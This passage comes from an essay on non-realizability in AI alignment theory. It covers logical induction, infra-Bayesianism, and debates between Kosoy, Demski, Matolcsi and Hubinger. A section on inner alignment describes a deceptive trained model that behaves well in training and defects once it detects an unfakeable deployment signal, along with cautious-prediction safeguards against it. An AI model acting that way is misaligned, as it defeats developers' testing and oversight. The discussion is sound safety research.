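cut off at 0 and 1. Traders must respond continuously to prices, so this rule is continuous, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set of prices stays the same under it. At those prices the firm doesn't trade, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, which can't earn a profit. Suppose that at price p one trader would buy 2 · (0.9 − p) shares of a sentence and another would buy 0.6 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their orders cancel at p = 0.8.

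The algorithm searches through fractions to find a close approximation to such prices. At the approximate prices, the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and less than $1 in total.

### A trader that knows one pattern

Suppose a slow program prints an endless series of bits. Every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are so hard to compute that they look like coin tosses. Let Sₙ be the sentence "bit 2n equals bit 2n − 1". The deductive process will eventually prove each Sₙ by running the program, though this may take much longer than n days.

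One trader buys a share of Sₙ on day n if the price is below $0.90, then waits for the proof before buying again. It never has more than $0.90 at risk, and each purchase earns at least $0.10. If the price of Sₙ on day n fell below $0.90 infinitely often, this trader's profit would have no limit. So from some day on, the price is always at least $0.90. The same argument works for $0.99 and $0.999, so the price converges to 1, however long the proofs take. (To respond continuously, the trader has to reduce its orders gradually as the price nears its limit.)

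This trader makes no predictions about the odd bits, and it can't predict whether a given even bit is 0 or 1. Another trader might have no information about the program and use only the fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be false. If shares in the two cost $0.40 and $0.50, it buys both for $0.90 and is sure to get $1. Unlike a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction, a trader only has to be right about what it bets on, so no trader needs a true model of the world. The lamp that made the bird abandon its best hypothesis would not cost a trader any money if it bet only on seeds.

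A pattern may also take effect very slowly in this construction. The firm gains less than $1 and the other traders can lose at most $2, so the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars gains less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, this bound is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If it earns $0.10 per bargain, the bound allows nearly 10³² bargains. A trader that reinvests nearly everything multiplies its money by at least 1/0.9 with each purchase, so it reaches the bound after about 675 purchases. But it has to wait for a proof before it can reinvest, so if each proof takes a million years, it can do little about wrong prices in the meantime.

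### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone, including that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving from below $0.40 to above $0.60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, assigning 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that the axioms refute. When used to forecast bit strings, they also dominate Solomonoff's mixture, meaning that they never fall below a fixed fraction of its probabilities.

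The argument about Sₙ applies to any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down. For the odd-numbered bits, the price of "this bit is 1" converges to 50% if no efficient strategy, even one that looks at the prices, can pick out a subset of those bits in which one value is more common than the other.

Calibration is harder to guarantee. Among sentences given a probability near 80%, the share that are true converges to about 80% if it converges at all. Otherwise it returns to near 80% infinitely often but can be far off in between. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100 sentences and so on, where all the sentences in a group are true or false together depending on a digit of π that nobody can predict. The right probability for each sentence at the time of the forecast is 50%. Yet after a group of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of all the sentences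 so far have been true, and if the next ten billion are false, the share falls to about 10%. The average error shrinks to zero if each answer is available before the next forecast.

A logical inductor also learns to predict its own prices accurately. Consider the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.5". If the price were clearly below 0.5, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it; if the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. As n grows, the price converges so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, whereas a logical inductor avoids it because traders see prices only to finite precision.

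All these results concern the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. No computable formula can tell us how long to wait until a theorem's price stays above any given level below 1. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1, so with such a formula we could wait, look at the price and decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general.

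### Oscillating beliefs

A logical inductor's probabilities converge, unlike those of a Bayesian who watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. If the Bayesian starts with equal weights on both, the weight on the 80% hypothesis is 1/17, or 0.06, when tails lead by two, and 16/17, or 0.94, when heads lead by two. With probability 1, the tosses move between these two leads infinitely often. A trader who could buy and sell shares in the 80% hypothesis at prices equal to its weight would make $0.88 per share each time the weight rose from 0.06 to 0.94, with only $0.06 at risk at the start.

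Abram Demski raised the problem with Kosoy in a forum exchange, asking whether anything prevents infra-Bayesian beliefs from oscillating or whether this is part of what it means for a class to be learnable. Kosoy agreed that these questions needed work but thought it clear that something like the absence of traps is enough for learnability. For example, if there are finitely many laws and time consists of episodes that don't affect one another, the agent can use the bandit algorithm Exp3 to choose which law's best policy to follow in each episode.

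Kosoy's answer secures low regret without requiring stable beliefs. An agent using Exp3 may switch between laws indefinitely, provided its average loss is low enough. The probability a logical inductor assigns to any one sentence must converge, but convergence alone doesn't limit an agent's losses.

Demski's wider position is a form of radical probabilism, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that a rational change of belief need not come from conditioning on a definite observation. For example, people sometimes sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion but no new evidence they can name. In a logical inductor, prices may move for any reason, as long as no efficient trader can exploit the changes. Demski thinks this account also fits human preferences, which develop as people reflect, better than a fixed but unknown utility function does.

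Kosoy replied that such changes are equivalent to ordinary updating on hidden evidence. An agent that can run programs gets evidence from their outputs, and this can change its beliefs about the outside world without any new observation. Demski agreed that the changes can be described this way but preferred a general test of rational change that doesn't require anyone to specify the hidden evidence. Kosoy also found it fairly easy to imagine that people do have a fixed utility function, and put little weight on arguments that rest on assumptions about the nature of human values.

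### Good prices and bad decisions

Kosoy's more basic objection was that an agent has no reason to fear traders whose trades are impossible in its environment. On this view, beliefs matter only because they help an agent act well, so a standard for beliefs should follow from a standard for action. Demski conceded this weakness and hoped for a formal connection to more practical criteria. In the criterion's defence, Demski pointed out that arguments about exploitation imply many properties desirable for other reasons.

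The sentence about its own price shows how serious the gap can be. Suppose an agent may bet on it each day at the same odds Omega offered. The agent guesses "true" if the price is at least 0.5 and "false" otherwise, so it is wrong every time. When the price is close to 0.5, the bet looks slightly favourable, but the agent loses 1 each day. The prices still satisfy the criterion because the environment reacts to arbitrarily small differences in price, which traders can't do.

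Demski proposed that the agent instead use the prices to estimate the expected utility given each action, and take the action with the highest estimate. It could then learn that betting on this sentence is followed by losses. Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem about such agents before accepting that they solve the problems Demski had in mind. One of those problems involves an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed at some time, and which can always put off pressing it until tomorrow. Demski argued informally that an agent using a logical inductor would eventually press it, since the price of "the button will be pressed one day" can't converge to 1 if nobody ever presses it. Kosoy doubted that a theory of rationality needs to allow goals about an unlimited future.

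Speed is another weakness by Kosoy's standards. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that a theory of agents should establish which facts agents can learn and how much time or data they need, because an AI system meant to learn human values must do so within a practical period. Logical induction establishes only what is learnable. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that logical induction gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs and no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do.

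A logical inductor also does not select calculations by how useful they are. It works through its list of traders on a fixed schedule, whether or not the sentences they trade on are relevant to any decision. The agents in Kosoy's agenda that choose which programs to run could in principle learn which calculations are useful.

### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices, each with finitely many options and a reward between 0 and 1. In every round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, rather than describing the world.

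An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the total of rewards minus promises in these tests must fall without limit.

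Oesterheld and colleagues test this on an offer that refers to the agent. Option A pays ½. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts and always chose the best option would face a contradiction, because whichever option it knew it would choose, the other would be worth more.

The hypothesis "take A and get ½" is always correct, so under the new criterion the agent can't keep estimating less than ½. To earn that much on average, it has to choose A nearly always. The hypothesis "take B and get 1" fails every test. An agent could test it in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which makes 1000 tests in a million rounds. These tests reduce the agent's total reward by 500 units, or 0.0005 per round, and they yield 1000 units less than the hypothesis predicted.

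More generally, if one option always guarantees a reward of at least l, such an agent earns at least l on average in the long run. So it would learn to decline the bet on the self-referring sentence. It also learns to value a lottery at its average payoff when the outcome looks random to it. In one example, it chooses between a fixed payment and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to choose the digit when the fixed payment is below ½ and the fixed payment when that is above ½.

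When these agents play games with each other, they can converge to any pattern of play that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with Leike's payoffs, an agent can secure ¼ by defecting, so mutual cooperation, which gives each agent ¾, is possible. The theory doesn't predict which pattern will emerge. It also assumes the agent cares only about the current round's reward, so it doesn't cover giving up a little now to gain more later.

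### Where the theories compete and where they might meet

Both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism can learn the pattern in the even bits without a model of the odd ones. A logical inductor treats bits it can't feasibly predict, such as the odd ones, as coin tosses, so an agent using its prices would bet on them at Omega's odds and come out ahead. An infra-Bayesian agent whose only true law leaves the odd bits open would decline these bets and miss the gain. Strictly speaking, adding a law that the odd bits are fair coin tosses doesn't help, because the program is deterministic and so doesn't obey that law. But if the odd bits depend on the agent's guesses, it is right to decline the bets.

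When offered options A and B, an infra-Bayesian agent takes A at once if its law allows B's reward to be anything from 0 to 1, because B's worst case is then 0. A boundedly rational inductive agent makes the same choice only after an unknown number of failed tests, but it doesn't need a law that describes the offer correctly.

The two theories also have different limitations. Infra-Bayesian regret bounds hold at every finite time and have explicit growth rates such as √N, but only for restricted classes of laws. Logical induction covers every pattern that an efficient trader can exploit, but gives no usable rate for any of them. For an agent that must act within a human lifetime, the infra-Bayesian guarantee is more valuable, provided its class contains an informative true law. Infra-Bayesianism also covers decisions with delayed consequences, which bounded inductive rationality leaves out,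 though neither theory protects an agent from traps.

Demski suspected that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, but didn't claim that the first could replace the second. The suggested link was a market with a gap between buying and selling prices, like Ingrid's offers to buy at 0.25 and sell at 0.75. A logical inductor has only one price for each sentence, so it can't distinguish a bit that behaves like a coin toss from one that an opponent may choose.

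The combination could also start from the infra-Bayesian side. A law might specify only that a certain program gives reliable advice in certain situations. Kosoy was fairly confident that laws of this kind could represent any agent Demski had in mind, but acknowledged that treating every hypothesis as a black box would require too much data and computation. Kosoy suggested a compromise in which such programs are parts of hypotheses that also have some explicit structure.

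Two results from 2025 move in this direction. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds rely on a betting market, one of the main devices of logical induction. The reflective universal inductor of Meulemans and colleagues lets programs consult the forecasts they help determine, much as traders see the prices they influence. Wyeth described it as halfway between logical induction and Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle. Neither result provides a market with two prices for each sentence.

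## Is non-realizability the central obstacle for a theory of alignment?

Reflective oracles, infra-Bayesianism and logical induction all try to help learners that cannot hold an exact, usable model of the world. Whether AI alignment depends on such help is a separate question. Kosoy thinks it does, and her statements between 2016 and 2023 fit together into one argument:

1. To trust a powerful AI system, people need a mathematical theory in which they can prove that its design is aligned.
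2. Such a proof is useful only if its assumptions hold in the real world.
3. The real world includes other agents, the people the system serves and the system itself, and it is not in any hypothesis class that the system could use.
4. Most guarantees for agents assume that the true environment is in the class.
5. A theory of alignment therefore needs guarantees for the non-realizable case.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues for proving that AI designs are aligned. Such a proof would replace a series of doubtful steps with a list of assumptions to check, though it would not make anyone certain that a design is aligned. Cryptographers also have to check the assumptions behind their proofs, since a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Kosoy thinks experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory nobody can be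 confident that the results carry over to larger systems or new designs. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Kosoy said that anyone who wants such proofs will have to deal with non-realizability at some point.

Kosoy's most important example in 2016 of something outside the hypothesis class was a human. Some alignment proposals rely on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Because the system can't simulate a human exactly, Kosoy saw no way to prove much about these proposals under realistic assumptions without solving the grain-of-truth problem. In 2020, Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, extended the point to general AI, whose environment is the whole world, and called the realizable setting "usually only a toy model".

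A false model of a person can do harm. Suppose a household robot is learning whether someone prefers tea or coffee. It has two hypotheses: the person prefers tea and chooses it 80% of the time, or prefers coffee and chooses tea 20% of the time. In fact, the person prefers tea but often takes coffee out of habit, and chooses tea only 40% of the time. After 100 choices, the odds wrongly favour a preference for coffee by about a trillion to one, as with the 20% and 80% coins.

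Credal sets would prevent this mistake, but they wouldn't tell the robot which drink the person prefers. Suppose the robot assumes that people who prefer tea choose it between 30% and 90% of the time, and that people who prefer coffee choose tea between 10% and 70% of the time. A person who chooses tea 40% of the time fits both hypotheses, so the robot stays unsure and has a reason to ask. A regret bound would not be enough either, because the robot's loss depends on a preference it never observes.

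If the premises are true, a theory of this kind has to deal with non-realizability, but it doesn't follow that this is the main difficulty. The argument also has a gap, because a false hypothesis can be close enough to the truth to do no harm, as meteorologists' models often are. Kosoy therefore needs the further claim that errors about people, other agents or the AI itself can be harmful. They are harmful in the case of the tea drinker, and when an opponent does the opposite of what the learner predicts.

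### How Kosoy ranks the problem

On AXRP, Kosoy gave three reasons for working on non-realizability. One was to understand what it means for a learner to operate in a world it can't describe. Another was the need for provable guarantees. The third was that several problems lead back to non-realizability: agents that are part of the physical world, agents that reason about improving themselves, and decisions that someone else can predict.

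Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a predictable decision. Omega puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the player will also take a second box containing $1,000. Kosoy called such problems a special case of non-realizability, because a player can't predict Omega if Omega can predict the player.

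This claim is too broad for the original puzzle, as Kosoy later acknowledged. A learner who plays it repeatedly needs only the hypothesis that taking one box is followed by a million dollars, which is an ordinary environment. The claim fits counterfactual mugging better. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays a million dollars, but only to a player who would have paid on heads. A player willing to pay gains $499,950 on average. Omega's payment depends on what the player would have done, so no rule based only on past actions and observations describes the game.

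By 2023, non-realizability had a smaller place in Kosoy's account. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists five key problems with AIXI as a model of an ideal agent:

- Real agents have limited time and memory.
- AIXI does well on average over its prior, but has no guarantee for any particular environment.
- AIXI's goals concern only what it observes, whereas people care about things they don't observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria.
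- AIXI judges hypotheses by how simply they describe its own observations, so it treats its own viewpoint as privileged. Physicists look for simple laws of the universe instead.
- The theory describes ideal agents and doesn't explain how to recognize real ones or infer what they want.

Non-realizability is one of three difficulties that contribute to the lack of guarantees, along with traps and environments that hide their rewards behind a password. Kosoy regards traps and passwords as problems with how theorists define guarantees, but non-realizability might be a problem with how they define the agent. Still, only three of the eighteen numbered research directions appear under the non-realizability heading, though some of the others are also relevant to it. Kosoy complains that people often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda.

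The work of Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), has a similar balance. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's request for funding to hire a third researcher, lists three main research areas. One is how learners can exploit the way the world is built from parts, which could greatly reduce the data and computation they need. Another is agents that reason about their own computations. The grain-of-truth problem appears by name only in the third, the theory of several interacting agents, where the group hopes to avoid it with infra-Bayesian methods.

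The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also draws on Kosoy's programme. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, AISI cites Kosoy in asking for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows both planning and regret calculations in polynomial time, so that alignment proofs apply to systems that can run on real hardware. This is mainly a request for tractability, the first of Kosoy's five problems.

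Non-realizability can therefore fairly be called central to infra-Bayesianism, since Kosoy and Appel designed the theory to deal with it. But "central" is too strong for its place in Kosoy's view of alignment as a whole. In 2023 Kosoy argued that any basic aspect of agency matters for alignment, because an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems, and an AI that has it without anyone understanding why is probably misaligned. This argument supports work on the other four problems as much as work on non-realizability.

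### Whether alignment needs proofs

Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism for three months under Kosoy's mentorship, argues against proofs by comparing the first dangerous AI systems to Napoleon. Napoleon pursued his goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he learned something new. But a mathematical account of the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would not have helped British generals predict his movements, or helped a teacher raise him to be more peaceful. Matolcsi expects the first systems that could take over the world to be as far from any ideal agent as Napoleon was.

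He also explains why someone might hope for more from theory. In chess, the minimax algorithm considers every possible continuation and picks the best move. No computer can run it for a whole game, but one can prove that it never loses to scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate. So it is reasonable to expect that a strong chess program won't either, and this reasoning is easier than analyzing the program's neural network. However, the comparison depends on knowing the rules of chess exactly, and an agent in the open world doesn't know the rules of its environment that way. Anyone who wants to use ideal agents to predict real ones therefore has to deal with non-realizability first.

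In a 2025 forum exchange, one commenter applied the objection to agents built on large language models. The commenter expected that any competitive version of infra-Bayesianism would be a change to how developers train these agents, meant to make them more cautious in unfamiliar situations, and that it would keep a general pessimism about uncertainty but few of the theorems. The commenter also doubted that results for environments without traps are relevant to making such an agent safe.

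Kosoy replied that making language-model agents safer is probably not a workable route to aligned AI, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can judge with much confidence which routes are promising. Kosoy wanted this theory to be complete in the way that complexity theory is. Complexity theorists have yet to prove major conjectures, but they know what computational complexity is and can determine it for many problems.

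Whether this reply is enough depends on how much time there is. In 2025 Kosoy thought there were probably more than fifteen years left, and that no method would make much difference within two. If powerful systems arrive much sooner, a theory that takes a decade will be too late, even if it addresses the right problem. AI systems might shorten the work. A reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested that automated researchers might solve Kosoy's problems, and remarked that many people hope to automate alignment research but few think about what the automated researchers should do. An AI model has already improved one regret bound in the theory. Another reviewer thought that safety research based on AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automation.

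The objection applies only to the need for proofs. Someone who doesn't want a theorem need not worry that its assumptions are false, but false models remain a practical problem, because the robot that misjudges the tea drinker makes the same mistake whether or not anyone tries to prove something about it.

### Whether traps or tractability matter more

Regret bounds normally assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, but many of the outcomes that alignment researchers fear most are irreversible. Matolcsi therefore considers such traps the most serious flaw in AIXI as a model of a real agent, and infra-Bayesianism was not designed to deal with them. AISI raises a related concern about methods for supervising AI systems, where existing theorems bound the average error rate but in some settings "even a single error could cause large-scale harm". An average regret of 0.001 per step over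 a million steps allows a thousand steps with the worst possible loss.

The case for tractability as the central obstacle is even stronger, because in Kosoy's account limited computing power keeps the real world out of an agent's hypothesis class. Traps make the computational problem worse. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, if an environment may contain traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

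Kosoy answers that theorists have to solve all of these problems. Even if they assume that there are no traps, they still lack good guarantees for agents in non-realizable environments. A solution to traps that assumes one of the agent's hypotheses is true could also fail when none is. In one approach in the agenda, the agent starts with some actions that designers know to be safe, and by exploring these it may gradually discover that others are safe too. But the agent relies on its hypotheses to decide what is safe. If all of the bird's hypotheses imply that levers of the same colour work alike, but one of those levers breaks the seed dispenser, trying the safe ones will convince the bird that the harmful one is safe.

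So a theory of traps can't ignore non-realizability. The reverse is also true, since a regret bound for non-realizable environments without traps doesn't even partly solve the problem of irreversible harm. Tractability is harder to separate from the rest. If agents could use a broad prior efficiently, its hypotheses would still all be false, but some might be close enough to the truth for an ordinary agnostic guarantee to suffice.

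### Systems that work without a true model

Neural networks are useful for many tasks even though they don't contain an exact model of the world, so the important question may be how they generalize, meaning how they behave on inputs unlike their training data. A critic of learning theory made this point in another forum exchange, using a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A network trained on the correct labels also recognizes new digits, but the same network can memorize randomly assigned labels and learn nothing that helps with new digits. The network's design therefore can't explain its success without some assumption about the data, and the critic complained that theorists seemed reluctant to make one.

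A defender of infra-Bayesianism answered that the theory does make such an assumption, which is that some useful partial description of the world is true. This could have been false, since in some conceivable worlds nobody could predict anything without tracking every particle. In the actual world, simple rules at a small scale often produce simple behaviour at a large scale, so people can predict where a ball will land while knowing nothing about its atoms. The critic found the assumption convincing but did not think the research so far had made much progress with it. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi similarly called the current general guarantees "pretty weak" but thought the theory might bring an answer closer.

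Part of the generalization problem has nothing to do with non-realizability. AISI points out that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and differ elsewhere. Suppose a learner's hypothesis class contains the rule its designers intended and another rule that gives the same answers in training but different ones afterwards. The problem is then realizable. But if the prior favours the unintended rule by a thousand to one, no amount of training data will change those odds, and the learner will follow the unintended rule when the two first disagree. Having a grain of truth does not help if that first disagreement is catastrophic.

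### A proposed solution to inner alignment

Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained for. Training could produce a model with aims of its own, which predicts well in order to survive training and then gives a harmful answer at a critical moment. Michael Cohen and co-authors proposed a formal solution for a Bayesian learner that imitates a person. The learner keeps many hypotheses about what the person would do, acts only when the leading ones predict the same action, and otherwise asks the person. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, no harmful hypothesis can control the learner's actions.

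Prior weight on the truth is essential here. If the true hypothesis μ has prior weight w, its posterior weight is w · μ(h)/ξ(h), where ξ is the Bayesian mixture. By a standard result known as Ville's inequality, the probability that ξ(h)/μ(h) ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

w(μ | h) > δ · w at every step, forever.

For w = 1/1000 and δ = 0.01, there is a 99% chance that the true hypothesis's weight always stays above 1/100,000. A learner that consults every hypothesis above this weight consults at most 100,000, and very probably always includes the true one.

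Without a true hypothesis, this protection disappears. Suppose the person chooses one of two options 51% of the time, and the best harmless hypothesis puts this at 50%. A harmful hypothesis predicts the 51% exactly until the day it departs from what the person would do. The harmless one averages about 0.0002 more units of log loss per choice. If the two start with equal weight, the harmless one's weight typically falls below 1/100,000 after about 58,000 choices. The learner then stops consulting it, and nothing blocks the harmful action.

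In the comments on the proposal, Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term inner alignment, disagreed about its main weakness. Hubinger thought it was the gap between Bayesian learners and deep learning. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its errors, produces one model rather than a Bayesian learner's list of weighted hypotheses. Training several networks might not help, because networks trained the same way tend to behave alike.

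Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm must be approximately Bayesian, in the sense that it learns quickly relative to some rich prior. She also suggested a way to get a cautious predictor from deep learning. Developers would train a network on artificial environments drawn from a prior that favours simple programs, and let it choose between making a prediction and asking the user. Asking would earn 0, and a prediction would earn

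1 − (1 − δ) · max over outcomes i of (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε),

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome i, qᵢ is the true one, which the developers know, and δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. Giving an outcome a probability of 0.01 when the true figure is 0.001 earns −3.95, so an uncertain network does better to ask. Kosoy thought that this exact formula was probably not quite right.

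Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could behave well in training and wait for a sign of deployment that developers can't fake, such as the factors of a published number that nobody knows how to factor. Kosoy answered that the network couldn't distinguish the real world from artificial environments if both were drawn from the same prior. Testing it in n artificial environments would then reduce its chance of failing to roughly 1/n. Hubinger thought that a competitive system would need text from the internet, which would reveal a lot about its situation. Kosoy interpreted this as doubt about realizability, and said that assumption was the proposal's main weakness.

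Hubinger and Kosoy were using "realizability" in different ways. Hubinger meant only that the true model has positive prior weight, and thought this didn't help if a deceptive model has more weight and fits the training data equally well. Kosoy meant that one can treat the real environment as a draw from the prior, with guarantees that depend on that environment's prior weight. Hubinger then agreed that the difficulty lies in realizability under Kosoy's definition, but doubted that the assumption was useful in practice.

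If a network fails in a share f of environments drawn from the prior, its chance of failing in an environment with weight w is at most f/w. For w = 1/1000 and f = 1/1,000,000, that is 0.1%. If the real world takes 500 bits to describe, w is about 2^(−500), and developers would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ tests to bring the bound below 1. Kosoy was right that the guarantee requires the prior to include the real world, but including it with a tiny weight is almost as useless here as leaving it out. Developers would need a prior that gives the real world substantial weight, or a guarantee that doesn't depend on that weight.

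They also disagreed about whether training would find an honest predictor. Kosoy argued that a deceptive model must encode when its prediction is false, so a training process able to find that model could also find one that uses the same information to abstain. Hubinger replied that almost any simple goal can lead a model to behave well during training, whereas a goal that people would be happy with takes much more information to specify. Kosoy answered that the reward for cautious prediction is not complicated. They did not resolve this disagreement, which is about how training selects among models and would arise even if the class contained the truth.

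### What evidence would settle the matter

An experiment based on Kosoy's proposal could separate the two explanations. Researchers could train cautious predictors on environments drawn from a known prior, then test them on new draws from that prior and on environments outside it. Frequent confident errors on new draws would support Hubinger's explanation, since those environments are realizable by design. Failures only outside the prior would support Kosoy's. The experiment would be less informative about deception, because small networks may be unable to plan it.

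An alignment theorem that made a difference to a real system would be the most useful evidence in the dispute about proofs. An example would be a proof that an agent can learn what a person wants even though none of its hypotheses describes the person exactly, using a realistic amount of data and an algorithm that developers can run. If researchers used such a theorem to predict a failure in a trained system before anyone had seen it, Matolcsi would have reason to reconsider his comparison with Napoleon. Kosoy would have reason to reconsider if researchers kept correctly predicting how larger systems behave in new situations from experiments on smaller ones, without a theory of agents.

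Theoretical results could help show which problems matter more. If someone found a broad class of environments that agents can learn efficiently, and showed that small errors in the best hypothesis cause only small losses, non-realizability would be a minor technical matter and traps would be the larger remaining obstacle. The known lower bounds rule this out for some classes of environments, but not for every class that might describe the real world. If theorists instead proved that every broad and tractable class allows small errors to cause large losses, unless its hypotheses leave part of the world undescribed, Kosoy's original emphasis on non-realizability would be justified.
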